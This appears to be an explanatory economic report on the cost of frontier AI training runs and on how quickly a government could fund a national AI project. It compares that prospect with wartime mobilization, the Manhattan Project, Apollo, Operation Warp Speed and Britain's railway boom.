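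AI companies have overestimated how fast model costs would rise. In August 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might follow in 2025.

No developer has published the cost of its largest 2026 run, but the size of the machines sets rough bounds. On the same assumptions as for Grok 3, a run of 1e26 FLOP uses up about $90 million of chips, so most of the year's Claude models cost less than that to train. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene when much of the site was unfinished. *AI in 2030* reports that the length of frontier training runs has settled at around two months. A two-month run on everything operating at Abilene in April would have used up about $0.5 billion of chips, and one on the whole site in November about $1.3 billion.

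The largest run of 2026 therefore probably cost between a few hundred million dollars and a little over $1 billion, unless a developer combined several sites or trained for much longer. *AI in 2030* gives a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, which would have taken the cost from Grok 3's $360 million to about $1.8 billion by November 2026.

### A ceiling on one run and a ceiling on the industry

Carey, Cotra and the superforecasters estimated the cost of using chips for a run, while Epoch AI's scenarios give the price of buying the chips. The table converts each figure to the other measure, assuming a 100-day run on chips that last four years.

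| Estimate | Cost of use | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median for 2050 | $0.3 billion | $4 billion |
| Carey's limit for a company | $20 billion | $290 billion |
| Carey's limit for a government | $200 billion | $2.9 trillion |
| Cotra's forecast for 2040 | $100 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Cotra's cap, at 2026 US output | $320 billion | $4.7 trillion |
| Epoch AI's conservative scenario for 2030 | $2 billion | $30 billion |
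| Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030 | $14 billion | $200 billion |
| Epoch AI's aggressive scenario for 2030 | $68 billion | $1 trillion |

The conversion is rough, but it shows that "1% of output" can describe very different runs. If a government spends 1% of US output on chips, it can do a run that uses up about $22 billion of their value. To use up chip value equal to 1% of output within 100 days, someone would first have to install $4.7 trillion of chips, about five times what TrendForce's nine companies will invest in 2026. Cotra's cap is therefore a long-term limit that no one could reach within a year or two of deciding to.

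A limit on spending for one training run differs from a limit on spending across the industry, because the same chips can later be used to serve customers or train other models. The final training run of a model usually uses a small part of even the lab's research compute.

Some limits apply only to individual training runs. Developers avoid training for more than a few months because better chips and algorithms would make the model outdated. Lohn and Musser add that very large models cause data congestion between processors, so adding chips yields less than proportional gains. One owner, or one group of partners, also has to bear the risk that the run fails. The AI industry could therefore spend trillions of dollars a year without anyone attempting a $100 billion run.

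### What a $100 billion or $1 trillion run would have to earn

A company that buys chips for a run can recover the money over the life of the chips, partly by using them to serve customers. If it pays the same amount only to use chips, it owns nothing afterward except the model. Suppose investors want a 10% annual return, chips last four years, a model sells for two years before a better one replaces it, and half of all revenue goes to other costs.

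| What the money buys | Revenue needed for $100 billion | Revenue needed for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, recovered over four years | $63 billion a year | $630 billion a year |
| Use of chips, recovered over two years | $115 billion a year | $1.15 trillion a year |

*AI in 2030* finds that revenue at the leading labs had been growing two- to threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if that continued. That revenue would support $100 billion of chips, and perhaps several times more. A trillion dollars of chips would need revenue equal to about 1.3% of the $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn in a year, and a trillion dollars of chip use would need 2.3%. Those shares are small if AI can do much of the world's work, but investors would have to believe it can before the run began. If they gave the run a 50% chance of success, the revenue from a success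 would have to be twice as high. The cost of experiments and failed attempts would raise the required revenue further.

A government could pay for a run without expecting any revenue. Berg and Ho estimate that a US project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program could do a run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, twice the compute that *AI in 2030* forecasts for the largest run of 2030. A budget of $1 trillion would be about 3% of US output, well above the 1% limit used by Carey and Cotra. But both based their limit on projects to develop a new technology, and governments may pay more for a weapon that already works. Carey notes that US spending on nuclear weapons reached about 4.5% of output in the years after World War II. This figure is probably too high as an average, because it applies the defense budget of 1952, during the Korean War, to earlier years.

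Whether such a run is worth its cost militarily depends on how much it improves a country's chances against a rival. Suppose a government believes that falling behind a rival in AI would cost it $10 trillion, about a third of a year's US output. It should then pay $100 billion for a run that lowers the chance of falling behind by more than one percentage point, and $1 trillion for one that lowers it by more than ten. If the rival responds to a $1 trillion run with one of the same size, both governments will have spent $1 trillion, and the chances may return to where they were.

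## How fast governments raised spending in the Second World War and for Apollo

The United States raised its defense spending almost 50-fold between 1940 and 1944, in the largest mobilization in its history. The table shows defense spending, from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, and approximate aircraft output. Spending is by fiscal year, which then ran from July to June, and aircraft output is by calendar year.

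| Year | Defense spending | Multiple of previous year | Share of US output | Military aircraft built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $1.7 billion | | 1.7% | 6,000 |
| 1941 | $6.4 billion | 3.9 | 5.6% | 19,000 |
| 1942 | $25.7 billion | 4.0 | 17.8% | 48,000 |
| 1943 | $66.7 billion | 2.6 | 37.0% | 86,000 |
| 1944 | $79.1 billion | 1.2 | 37.8% | 96,000 |

The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) puts the share above 40% in both 1943 and 1944. Fiscal 1943 began in July 1942, when the buildup was still under way, which explains part of the difference.

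US defense spending first jumped before the country entered the war. It rose from $2.8 billion in calendar year 1940 to $15.4 billion in 1941, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment*, and Japan did not attack Pearl Harbor until December 1941. Germany's defeat of France in June 1940 had been enough to change minds in Washington. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a government can act abruptly on a foreign threat, though a large war had already begun in Europe.

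The economy had plenty of room to grow. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and about one in eighty in 1944. Output more than doubled in dollar terms, from about $97 billion to $209 billion. The 48-fold rise in defense spending therefore combines a 22-fold rise in its share of output with a 2.2-fold rise in output itself. Everything other than defense also grew, from about $95 billion to $130 billion, or 37%. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same years, so the civilian economy did not shrink by this measure. (Official prices understate wartime inflation, because price controls held them down and many goods, such as new cars, were not for sale.)

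### Taxes, bonds and the Federal Reserve

The government borrowed most of the money at first. According to *Federal Government—Outlays and Debt*, federal debt held by the public rose from $43 billion in 1940 to $128 billion in 1943, an increase equal to two-thirds of federal spending in those three years. Households bought war bonds, and banks and insurers bought other Treasury securities.

Higher taxes came later. In October 1942, Congress extended the income tax to tens of millions of people who had never paid it, and employers began withholding it from wages in July 1943. Tax revenue covered nearly half of federal spending in fiscal 1944.

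The Federal Reserve kept this borrowing cheap. From April 1942, it bought Treasury bills at a fixed yield of 0.375%, and it also held the yield on long-term bonds to about 2.5%. Net interest rose only from 0.9% of output in 1940 to 1.1% in 1944. The government could therefore place orders before raising the taxes to pay for them.

### From appropriations to aircraft

In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt called for enough factories to build 50,000 planes a year. Annual output did not pass that number until 1943. By the end of 1940, the military had signed contracts worth roughly $10 billion, but the government spent only $6.4 billion on defense in the fiscal year ending June 1941.

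Much of the delay came from building factories. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941, completed the first bomber there in the fall of 1942, and reached full production in 1944. The government likewise built plants and bases first, and most of the weapons followed. In DBnomics' *National defense (line 3)*, total defense investment peaks in 1943 at $38 billion. One part of it, in DBnomics' *National defense (line 8)*, peaks a year earlier at $10 billion, and its size and timing suggest that it covers buildings.

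Once the spare capacity was used up, more money could not buy more weapons. The military placed over $100 billion of orders in the first half of 1942, more than the whole economy had produced in 1940. Later that year, economists at the War Production Board, the agency that allocated industrial capacity, concluded that factories could not meet the plan for 1943. The military then cut the plan. Spending quadrupled in fiscal 1942 but grew by 19% in fiscal 1944.

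At the peak of wartime spending, most of the U.S. defense budget went to equipment and construction, as most AI capital expenditure does now. The U.S. Government's *Budget for Fiscal Year 2008, Historical Tables* puts defense investment in physical capital at 0.9% of output in 1940 and 30.3% in 1943.

### The Manhattan Project

No single decision created the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The program grew in steps. In October 1941, Roosevelt allowed research but not production. In December, the program's leaders gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue his work on separating uranium. By mid-1942, they were proposing a budget of about $84 million for 1943. On December 28, 1942, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants based on a report that listed $500 million in costs. The project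 ultimately cost about $2.2 billion.

In November 1942, Roosevelt's advisers moved three unproven production methods straight to full scale, skipping pilot plants. DuPont, the chemical company that was to build the plutonium works, thought mass production by 1945 was unlikely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told DuPont to start design and construction on December 1, a day before Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

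The investor in the earlier example had reason to wait when the odds were poor, because success would return only 1.6 times the cost. Groves and his superiors feared that Germany would build the bomb first and win the war. With so much at stake, it made sense to pay for several methods at once, even if most failed.

The haste also caused failures. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, rust and sediment short-circuited the magnets of the first machine for separating uranium, and the first four machines did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Builders were well into constructing a second uranium plant before anyone could make the filter it needed.

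Workers broke ground on a small reactor at Oak Ridge in February 1943, and it was producing plutonium by the end of November, 11 months after Roosevelt's approval. The large plants at Hanford, Washington, took another year. The army tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945, and dropped one on Hiroshima on August 6, a little over 31 months after the approval.

Records of the Manhattan Project's annual spending are poor. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1.9 billion to the end of 1945 and lists 1944 as the most expensive year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the peak at 0.4% of output and 1% of federal spending, but dates it to 1946. Those shares don't fit 1946, when federal spending was 25% of output, because 1% of it would have been 0.25% of output, not 0.4%. They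 fit 1944 or 1945 and imply peak-year spending of $0.8 to $0.9 billion, about ten times the budget proposed for 1943. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports spending of $100 million a month by mid-1944. A full year at that rate would have come to almost 0.6% of output, so spending probably did not stay that high for long.

Carey's limit for government spending on one training run, 1% of output, is therefore more than twice the share of output spent on the project in its peak year. It is close to the project's total cost as a share of one year's output.

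*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) finds that 73% of the project's spending to the end of 1945 went on plant and 27% on operations. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for only 4% of the total.

### Priority over other buyers

The project also needed materials that other war programs wanted, and the War Production Board required manufacturers to fill orders according to their priority ratings. The Manhattan District (1947), the army unit that ran the project, says in its own history that its general rating was at first no higher than that of other war construction, because a top rating would have attracted attention. But from September 1942, the district could give individual orders the highest rating, AAA, when a lower one would not get them delivered. In June 1943, the board also let it buy machine tools without prior approval.

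When copper ran short, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets at Oak Ridge. Electronic tubes, generators and skilled workers remained scarce even though the project had the highest priority. In the summer of 1943, a lack of labor and blueprints forced DuPont to stop work on the plutonium separation plants at Hanford.

According to the Department of Energy's history, Oak Ridge was using a seventh of all US electricity by the end of the war. Wellerstein thinks this is far too high and cites a study of the electricity records that puts the figure at about 0.9%. The lower figure is more believable, and it means the grid could meet the project's power needs without large cuts elsewhere.

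### Apollo

Congress agreed to fund the Apollo program in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person into space. NASA, the US space agency, spent $0.7 billion in fiscal 1961, $1.3 billion in 1962, $2.6 billion in 1963 and $4.2 billion in 1964. Its spending peaked at $5.9 billion in 1966, an eightfold rise in five years. Over the same period, it rose from 0.1% to 0.8% of US economic output.

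Apollo's peak share of US output depends on whether the rest of NASA is included. Berg and Ho use 0.8%, which covers all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service attributes $3.0 billion of the 1966 budget to Apollo alone, or 0.4% of output, the same as the Manhattan Project's peak. It also puts Apollo at 2.2% of federal spending. Lohn and Musser gave 2.2% as Apollo's share of US output, so they may have mistaken its share of federal spending for its share of output.

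NASA's spending peaked three years before the first moon landing in July 1969, because the agency had to develop rockets and build launch sites before it could fly. Spending fell to $4.3 billion by 1969 and to $3.3 billion, or about 0.25% of output, by 1973, after the last landing. Defense spending fell even faster after the war, from 37.5% of output in 1945 to 3.6% in 1948. Governments cut both budgets quickly once the goal was met, so a company that builds factories for a government project cannot count on years of further orders.

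### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its program to develop and supply Covid vaccines, on May 15, 2020. The program's initial budget was about $10 billion, much of it from a relief law that Congress had passed in March. By the end of the year, officials had committed about $13 billion to vaccine companies. Regulators authorized the first vaccine on December 11, less than seven months after the announcement.

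As in the Manhattan Project, officials backed several candidates at once and paid for large-scale production before they knew which would work. The Defense Production Act also gave them priority powers. Berg and Ho note that the government used this law more than 100 times during the pandemic.

Warp Speed is a much smaller precedent than the others. Its $13 billion was about 0.06% of US output, and it relied on years of earlier vaccine research. Moderna had begun testing its vaccine on people in March, two months before the program existed. Production still fell behind the program's goal of 300 million doses by January 2021, and companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month.

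### Comparing the speed of the increases

The Korean War is also a useful comparison because the US economy had much less slack in 1950 than in 1940. Defense spending rose from $13.7 billion in fiscal 1950 to $52.8 billion in 1953, according to Government Printing Office figures. The last row of the table gives the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, with the 2026 forecast as a share of US output.

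| Case | Largest rise in two years | Years to peak | Peak share of US output | Spare capacity at the start | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defense, 1940–44 | 15-fold | 4 | 38% | Large | Win a world war |
| Manhattan Project | About tenfold | About 2 | 0.4% | Little, but first claim on it | One weapon |
| US defense, 1950–53 | 3.4-fold | 3 | 14% | Some | Fight in Korea and rearm |
| NASA, 1961–66 | 3.4-fold | 5 | 0.8% | Some | Land on the moon by 1970 |
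| Operation Warp Speed | New program | Under 1 | 0.06% | Some | Covid vaccines |
| Hyperscalers, 2023–26 | 3.2-fold | 3 so far | 2.4% | Little | No single goal |

Hyperscalers have raised their spending about as fast as the government did for Apollo and the Korean War, and from a much larger base than NASA's. Among the programs that already had a budget, only the defense budget of 1940 and the Manhattan Project grew tenfold within two years. In 1940 the military could draw on idle workers and factories. The Manhattan Project could not, but it was small enough to take what it needed from the rest of the war effort.

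AI has little of the spare capacity that existed in 1940. A few plants, most of them owned by TSMC, make nearly all the advanced chips, and they are running at capacity. Three companies make most of the memory. Car companies could learn to build bombers in a year or two, but few factories can switch to making advanced chips, and new chip plants take years to build. Extra money therefore raises prices sooner than output, as it has for memory in 2026. A sudden rise in AI budgets today would probably look more like the mobilization after 1942, when orders exceeded what factories could make, than the mobilization of 1940.

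A government could partly repeat the Manhattan Project's way around shortages by using priority powers to take chips from other users for one training run. But the Manhattan Project took small amounts of many things, while an AI project would need a lot of one scarce product. Berg and Ho put 0.4% of US output at about $122 billion today, which is more than a tenth of what TrendForce's nine companies will spend in 2026.

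A government project would also need a goal that Congress could understand and pay for. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the bomb and the moon landing with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. President Jimmy Carter called that effort the "moral equivalent of war", but its funding peaked at 0.1% of GDP. The program was supposed to find alternatives to oil, protect the environment and produce technology that companies could sell, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Funding fell during the 1980s as oil became cheaper.

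Like energy research, AI has private customers and many possible uses. A government could still set a clear target, such as a training run of a certain size, but nobody knows what size would produce a decisive system. The bomb's designers had a similar problem. In 1942, they doubled their estimate of how much uranium or plutonium a bomb would need, and in July 1943 they warned that it would need three times as much as they had thought. Groves responded by doubling the size of the electromagnetic uranium plant.

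## What a government could spend on AI today, and how soon

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out if its government started a national AI project, brought private companies' AI chips under one organization, and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at its peak. They assumed that the money and political support would be available so that they could look for physical limits. NASA's peak share, 0.8% of GDP, would be about $244 billion a year in 2025.

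### Epoch AI's calculation for 2027

The first estimate multiplies three years of that budget by the computing speed a dollar buys:

**0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2e29 FLOP**

The bracket adds up three yearly budgets, with each dollar buying 30% more speed than it did the year before. The other factors come from the earlier $100 billion example, including its adjustments for non-hardware costs (0.8) and 8-bit arithmetic (2). The government would end up with the equivalent of about 17 million H100s, and its training run would be 300 times as large as Grok 3's.

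Berg and Ho then estimate how many chips the country would have without the project. They use Nvidia's sales and the US share of world AI compute to value the AI hardware in the United States in 2025 at $99 billion after depreciation. If sales stayed on trend, US buyers would spend an average of about $230 billion a year, and the country would have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. On the assumptions above, those chips could do 1.9e29 FLOP in 100 days, close to Berg and Ho's main result of 2e29. They also mention 3e29, which is more than these inputs give. Epoch AI had expected training runs of this size around 2030, so the project would be about two years ahead of trend.

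The two budgets, $244 billion and $230 billion, are almost the same. Even in 2025, the project would have spent about as much as private buyers were going to, so much of the acceleration would have come from using the chips for a single run. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times more compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

Their estimate that the run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity looks too low. The 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 could cover that amount, but they appear to assume that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed draws only 40% of its peak power, and real chips draw much more. OpenAI's Abilene site has 824 megawatts for about a million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 22 gigawatts, and at the ratio planned for Stargate as a whole they would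 need about 12. A government could spread the run over several sites, but it could not rely on one cluster of new gas plants to power it.

Berg and Ho give other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project but also cut off its chip supply. A surge of orders would raise prices. Money does little to shorten the tests that engineers run at intermediate sizes. The schedule is also optimistic, because three full years of purchases by the end of 2027 would have had to begin in January 2025, six months before the article came out.

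### The same sum in late 2026

Adding an Apollo-sized budget would have doubled hyperscalers' 2024 capital expenditure of $241 billion. Fitzgerald's 2026 tally for four companies, $720 to $740 billion, is three times that budget. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, writes that the total could reach $828 billion with SpaceX, which owns xAI. By comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense.

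ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) puts AI's share of capex at roughly 75% for a similar group of companies. At that share, the four are spending about $550 billion on AI this year, still more than twice the Apollo-sized sum.

At 0.8% of 2026 output, the government would spend $256 billion. Abilene cost $31.2 billion for about a million H100-equivalents, so at that price the government could buy about 8 million in a year, enough for a training run of 5.7e28 FLOP. The five largest hyperscalers already have more. They owned 71% of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and $550 billion would add 17 or 18 million at Abilene's price. They should own about 27 million at some point in 2027 without any government project. Some of those chips will be abroad, and high memory prices may have reduced the number, but private companies are acquiring hardware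 roughly on Berg and Ho's schedule.

If the government added $256 billion to what TrendForce's nine companies are spending, the total would rise by at most 27%. Chip factories are already full, so much of the extra money would raise prices or take chips from other buyers.

A project could still devote far more of the country's chips to a single training run, since the largest known runs use less than 1% of them. The government could use 27 million H100-equivalents for 100 days without buying them. At Abilene's price and with a four-year lifespan, the chips would lose about $58 billion in value during the run. Renting them at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $160 billion. Both figures are below one year of an Apollo-sized budget. Customers would bear the heavier burden, losing most of the country's AI services for more than three months.

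The government also controls land and some permits. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centers, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centers and power plants. Many projects, including SpaceX's two campuses, still need state and local approval.

A government promise to buy chips could matter more than cash. Chip and memory makers hesitate to build factories that take years to finish, because the boom may be over by then. A promise to buy the output would remove that risk, and it would cost nothing if private buyers took everything. If there were a one-in-five chance that the government had to buy $100 billion of unwanted chips, the promise would cost $20 billion on average.

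### From a vote in Congress to a payment

Before a US agency can spend money on a new program, Congress must pass an appropriation, which gives the agency legal authority to commit a certain sum. The White House budget office releases that authority in portions. The agency then signs contracts or awards grants, which are called obligations, and the Treasury makes payments, called outlays, as suppliers deliver. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more than Congress has provided.

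In an ordinary year, agencies begin planning their budgets about 18 months before the fiscal year starts in October, and Congress often fails to pass funding by then. In September 2026 it was again turning to a short-term funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Such bills usually keep existing programs running and forbid new ones.

Congress can move much faster in an emergency. On March 6, 2020, Trump signed a first Covid law worth $8.3 billion, 11 days after the White House asked for money. The CARES Act, worth about $2.2 trillion, or a tenth of US output, followed three weeks later. The CHIPS Act, a law to bring chip production back to the United States, took far longer.

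| Step | CARES Act | CHIPS Act |
|---|---|---|
| First bill in Congress | March 2020 | June 2020 |
| Law that provides the money | March 27, 2020 | August 9, 2022 |
| Applications open | April 3, 2020, for small-business loans | February 2023, for the first factories |
| Main commitments | $349 billion of loans by April 16, 2020 | Final awards to TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung in November and December 2024 |
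| Time from money to main commitments | 3 weeks | 27 to 28 months |

Most CARES Act money went out quickly because officials paid it by formula and did not have to judge one applicant against another. The IRS already had details of most households, and private banks handled the business loans. Paying so quickly also made fraud easier. The Small Business Administration's inspector general later estimated that $64 billion of the roughly $800 billion lent under the Paycheck Protection Program was potentially fraudulent.

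The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for chip factories. To decide which companies would get it, the Commerce Department hired staff, wrote rules, studied each company's finances and negotiated terms. It reached preliminary agreements with the largest companies in the spring of 2024 and final ones late that year. Companies then received the money in installments as they met construction goals. By August 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of an award of almost $7.9 billion, and the government agreed to pay the rest in return for shares.

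The same law gave chipmakers a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of a new factory, which Congress later raised to 35%. Any company that built a qualifying factory could claim the credit without going through an award process.

An AI project could move quickly or slowly, depending on what the government bought. Only a few companies rent out large amounts of compute, and they already have prices and standard contracts, so the government could probably sign with them in a few months, as Operation Warp Speed did with vaccine makers. If it wanted new chip factories, it would have to go through the same kind of negotiations as under the CHIPS Act and then wait for the factories to be built.

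### The Defense Production Act and federal credit

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to fill the government's rated orders before commercial ones, without waiting for new money. Orders rated "DX", the modern counterpart of the Manhattan Project's AAA, go ahead of those with the ordinary "DO" rating. The act also allows the government to make loans and promise purchases, but only with money from Congress. In 2025 Congress added $1 billion for this, less than half a percent of the Apollo-sized sum.

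Presidents have used the Defense Production Act for many purposes. In June 2026 Trump invoked it for munitions, citing limited capacity and weak supply chains (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). Money under the act has also gone to energy projects, including a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties now use the act to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. That wide definition would make it easier to apply the act to chips, power equipment and data centers.

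The act has no force abroad, however, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan and most advanced memory from South Korea. The president could make Nvidia serve the government first but could not order TSMC's Taiwanese factories to make more chips. Phillips (2026) reported in September, in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, that the act would expire in December 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Trump says the act and other existing laws already let him deal with threats from AI, but experts told Phillips that nobody has tested such laws on frontier models.

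Loans and guarantees let the government support far more spending than Congress appropriates. Under a 1990 law, the budget records the expected long-term cost of a loan instead of the amount lent. If officials expect to lose 5% of what they lend, an appropriation of $10 billion supports $200 billion of loans. Losses on AI loans would be hard to estimate, because disappointing returns could make many borrowers default at once.

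Federal credit for AI is politically sensitive. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a government guarantee would make chips cheaper to finance. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and OpenAI said it did not want guarantees for its data centers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the comparison with Apollo and the Manhattan Project does not justify unconditional support, and that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

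### Deficits and interest

The federal government has less room to borrow than it had before the Second World War. In fiscal 2025 it ran a deficit of about $1.8 trillion, close to 6% of output, even though unemployment was low. Debt held by the public was about 100% of output, up from 44% in 1940. Net interest payments were about $970 billion, or more than 3% of output, up from 0.9% in 1940.

An Apollo-sized project would add little to this burden. Borrowing $256 billion a year for three years at 4.5% would raise the government's annual interest bill by about $35 billion.

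A wartime share of output would be much harder to finance. Borrowing $13 trillion in one year would add more than 40% to the debt and almost $600 billion to annual interest. Lenders would probably demand higher rates. About a third of the existing debt comes due within a year, so each additional percentage point would cost another $100 billion a year once the government refinanced that third. The Federal Reserve could hold rates down, as it did in the 1940s, but it would risk high inflation or need price controls.

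### Public AI budgets in 2025 and 2026

Governments currently spend far less on AI than any of these scenarios assume. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy that uses AI to speed up scientific research. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, eight months after Trump's order. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies lead 19.

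The White House has compared the urgency of its $5 billion AI program to that of the Manhattan Project, but $5 billion is 2% of an Apollo-sized budget. The money mostly helps scientists use AI and does not pay for a frontier training run. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027, so some of the money may replace other research funding.

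The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, largely for drones and other vehicles. Its 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each.

China's government probably spends more on AI than any other. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that it would account for about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of the country's AI capital spending that year. That is about 8% of what four American companies plan to invest in 2026. It is also many times the 2018 estimates by Acharya and Arnold, but those covered research, while Bank of America's covers equipment and buildings. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that state policy and capital support the worldwide spread of China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

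In February 2025, the European Union announced InvestAI, a €200 billion program. Only €50 billion was to be public money, spread over several years, with the rest coming from companies. The program includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

Gulf governments invest mainly through state-owned funds, so their AI spending does not appear as a budget line. Saudi Arabia's fund created an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, with plans for 6 gigawatts of data centers by 2034. In October 2025 Abu Dhabi's MGX joined BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia in a $40 billion deal for Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, though buying an existing operator does not add any compute.

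A Gulf ruler can commit billions without a legislative vote, so these funds can move faster than Congress. But importing the best chips requires American permission. In November 2025, the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to Humain and the same number to the Emirati company G42.

### The dispute over a national project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI at least as capable as humans at every mental task. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

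The commission asked for authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, which would let the government commit to purchases beyond one annual budget. It also asked for a DX rating for AI equipment. Martina and Tong (2024) note that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. Congress has not funded such a program. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology from chips to finished models.

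Military importance alone has rarely led to a national project, though Situational Awareness relies on it to forecast one for AI. Electricity, steel and computing became essential to armed forces, but the US government left most of their production to private companies. It bought what it needed and kept only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the government controls almost the entire process of making them. If AI becomes useful in war only after engineers combine it with secret data and weapons, the Pentagon can guard the data and weapons and buy the AI from companies.

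The comparison with electricity fails if training a model is much harder than adapting it for military use. Suppose training takes a $100 billion data center, while a few engineers can adapt the model within months. A rival that steals the trained model then has nearly everything it needs, and the government has reason to protect data centers as closely as uranium enrichment plants.

Even then, the government could control AI without paying for it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government kept two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A government that can do this to privately owned models has less need to buy the companies or build its own data centers. Washington could therefore take control of frontier AI while total spending stayed the same or fell.

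Others argue that a national project would be a mistake. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes the comparison with nuclear weapons, partly because AI companies release their products to the public, which then decides how to use them. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to address the dangers of advanced AI, whereas the 2024 recommendation was to race. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), warned against a national project in The Economist (CAIS, *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI*, 2025). In a paper published the same month with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, he argued that China would see an American attempt to monopolize superintelligence as a threat and might sabotage it.

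Support in Congress also looks limited. Representative Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, writes in *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026) that the race with China depends on "smart policy, not government control". In October, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) described Congress and the president as far from consensus on the government's role. The pandemic showed that such views can change within weeks, but they changed only after the virus was already spreading in the United States.

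How much a national project could achieve would depend on when AI caused a similar shock. If AI takes over many ordinary jobs several years before it can do AI research on its own, a government would have time to pass a budget, sign contracts and gather the chips. But if the system that alarms Washington can already do that research, its developer could use it to build a stronger one before the first appropriation pays for any hardware.

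## How AI investment compares with the railway, telecom and cloud booms

Private investors have sometimes spent a larger share of national output on a new technology than the US government spent on Apollo. In 1847, British investors spent 7.3% of the country's output on railways, nine times NASA's peak share of US output. Such booms are a better guide than wars to how far companies might raise AI budgets on their own.

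### Britain's railway mania

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) compiles yearly figures that economic historians worked out long after the event. The table's second column gives the length of new railway line Parliament approved each year.

| Year | Miles approved | Railway investment | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% |
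| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million | 2.5% |

Almost all of this money came from individuals, whereas governments in other countries, including the United States, helped pay for railways. The British Parliament mainly decided which companies could force landowners to sell. Railways took half of all investment in Britain in 1847, up from a sixth in 1844. Other investment also grew over those years, from £25 million to £44 million, so the railways did not simply take money from other projects.

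Railway investors could commit far more money than they had in cash, because they paid for new shares in installments. A buyer put down a deposit, often about a tenth of the price, and the company collected the rest in "calls" as it built the line. Someone with £500 could subscribe to 100 shares at £50 each and owe another £4,500. Many buyers hoped to sell at a profit before the calls came, but whoever held the shares when a call came had to pay it. Approvals of new lines peaked in 1846, and spending peaked a year later. Odlyzko describes several years in which shareholders scrounged for money to keep construction going. Even in 1850, when almost nobody wanted new lines, companies spent more than in any year before 1845, because a railway had to be finished to earn even a little.

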